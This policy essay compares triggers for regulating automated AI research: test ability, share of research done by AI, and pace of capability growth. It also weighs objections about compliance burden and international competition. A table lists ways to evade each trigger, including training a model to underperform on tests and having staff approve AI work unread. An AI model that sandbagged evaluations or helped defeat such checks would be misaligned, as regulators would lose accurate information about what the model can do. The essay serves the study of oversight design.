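According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has left the exact threshold open but suggests perplexity as one common measure of progress. Perplexity gives a precise number, and models won't reach its limit soon. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A rule based on perplexity alone would miss that progress, so OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests.

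In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposes a temporary committee of both houses to deal with the danger of automated AI research, which it considers serious and urgent enough to call for decisive action. A joint committee could avoid the usual contest between the many committees with a claim to AI policy, but it might still fail. In 2011 Congress set up a joint select committee on the federal deficit and promised its proposals a quick vote, but the members could not agree on any.

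### Ability, use and pace compared

These policies and bills base their triggers on what a model does in tests, how much research AI actually does at a company, or how fast capability rises.

| Trigger | Likely false alarms | Likely misses | Ways to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability in tests | A strong model whose owner has few chips and does no AI research | Many copies of a weaker model in a well-organised laboratory; any model once the tests saturate | Submit a weaker model, use a poor scaffold, or train the model to underperform |
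| Research done by AI | Large amounts of routine coding and repair work | A few AI decisions that matter more than thousands of routine jobs | Have staff approve work unread, or move the research to another firm |
| Rise in capability | More chips, more staff or one human discovery | Acceleration from AI that other delays cancel out | Choose a fast baseline period, train for the benchmarks, or hold models back |

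A test of ability can give the earliest warning, because an evaluator can run it before a company starts using a model. But like a time horizon, the score doesn't measure how much research the company then has the model do.

Records of use would show that. Anthropic's policy already contains a small trigger of this type, since its risk reports must cover any internal model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". As with Epoch AI's scale, the difficulty is weighting each piece of work properly. Suppose a laboratory completes 10,000 research tasks in a month. AI does 9,990 routine ones, and people do the ten that determine the design of the next model. The laboratory reports 99.9% automation. If AI then takes over those ten, the figure rises by only a tenth of a percentage point.

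A pace trigger avoids this problem because it measures the result. But the result combines compute with algorithms, and Anthropic's example shows how a change in one can hide a change in the other. In a normal year, each contributes a factor of three. Suppose a company gets no more chips than the year before, but AI helps its researchers make algorithms nine times as efficient instead of three. Effective compute still rises ninefold, so the pace looks normal, although the company has made two normal years' algorithmic progress in one. Another company might raise its compute 27-fold and improve its algorithms at the old rate. Its effective compute would rise 81-fold, and a simple pace trigger would fire even though AI had contributed nothing new.

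Anthropic's condition that automation must plausibly explain the doubling would exclude the second company but miss the first. A regulator could identify the first by measuring algorithmic progress separately, but would need the records of experiments and training runs that companies guard most closely.

### Objections to such rules

One objection is that rules about automated research would burden ordinary use of AI tools. Nearly every software company now has AI write code, and some of that code ends up in AI products. A rule triggered by the share of work that AI does could cover a bank's programmers or a university laboratory. Safeguards can also be expensive. Few small companies could pay for the extra fifth of computing power that OpenAI estimated for monitoring its own work.

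This is a good reason to limit who must comply. The Monitoring Act applies only to frontier developers that want federal testing, and it relies largely on figures they can produce from existing records. A law could use a compute threshold to exempt small firms before the regulator examined anyone's research. It could also give the regulator a power like the European Commission's to designate an unusually efficient small laboratory.

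The other main objection is that a limit in one country would shift research abroad. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) contrasts politicians who want to constrain the pace of AI with those who want to strengthen American leadership and speed up adoption. Anthropic makes a similar argument about companies when it declines to adopt its strictest recommendations on its own. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

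The force of this objection depends on how strict the limit is and how fast rivals are moving. Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of a foreign rival and advances at twice the old pace, while the rival stays at the old pace. In a year the American laboratory makes 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival makes 12, so the lead grows by 12 months. If a limit holds the American laboratory to 1.5 times the old pace, its lead still grows by six months. But if the rival also reaches twice the old pace and ignores the limit, it catches up within a year.

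Amodei responds by proposing to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips, which make it harder for research to move or for a rival to speed up. OpenAI also wants several laboratories to adopt the same rules, so that none falls behind by holding back. Neither plan removes the risk, since a foreign government could agree to a limit and secretly exceed it. Verifying such an agreement would require measurements that each side trusted, and no country has them yet. The objection is much weaker against monitoring, because a company can tell NIST how much of its research is done by AI without slowing that research down.
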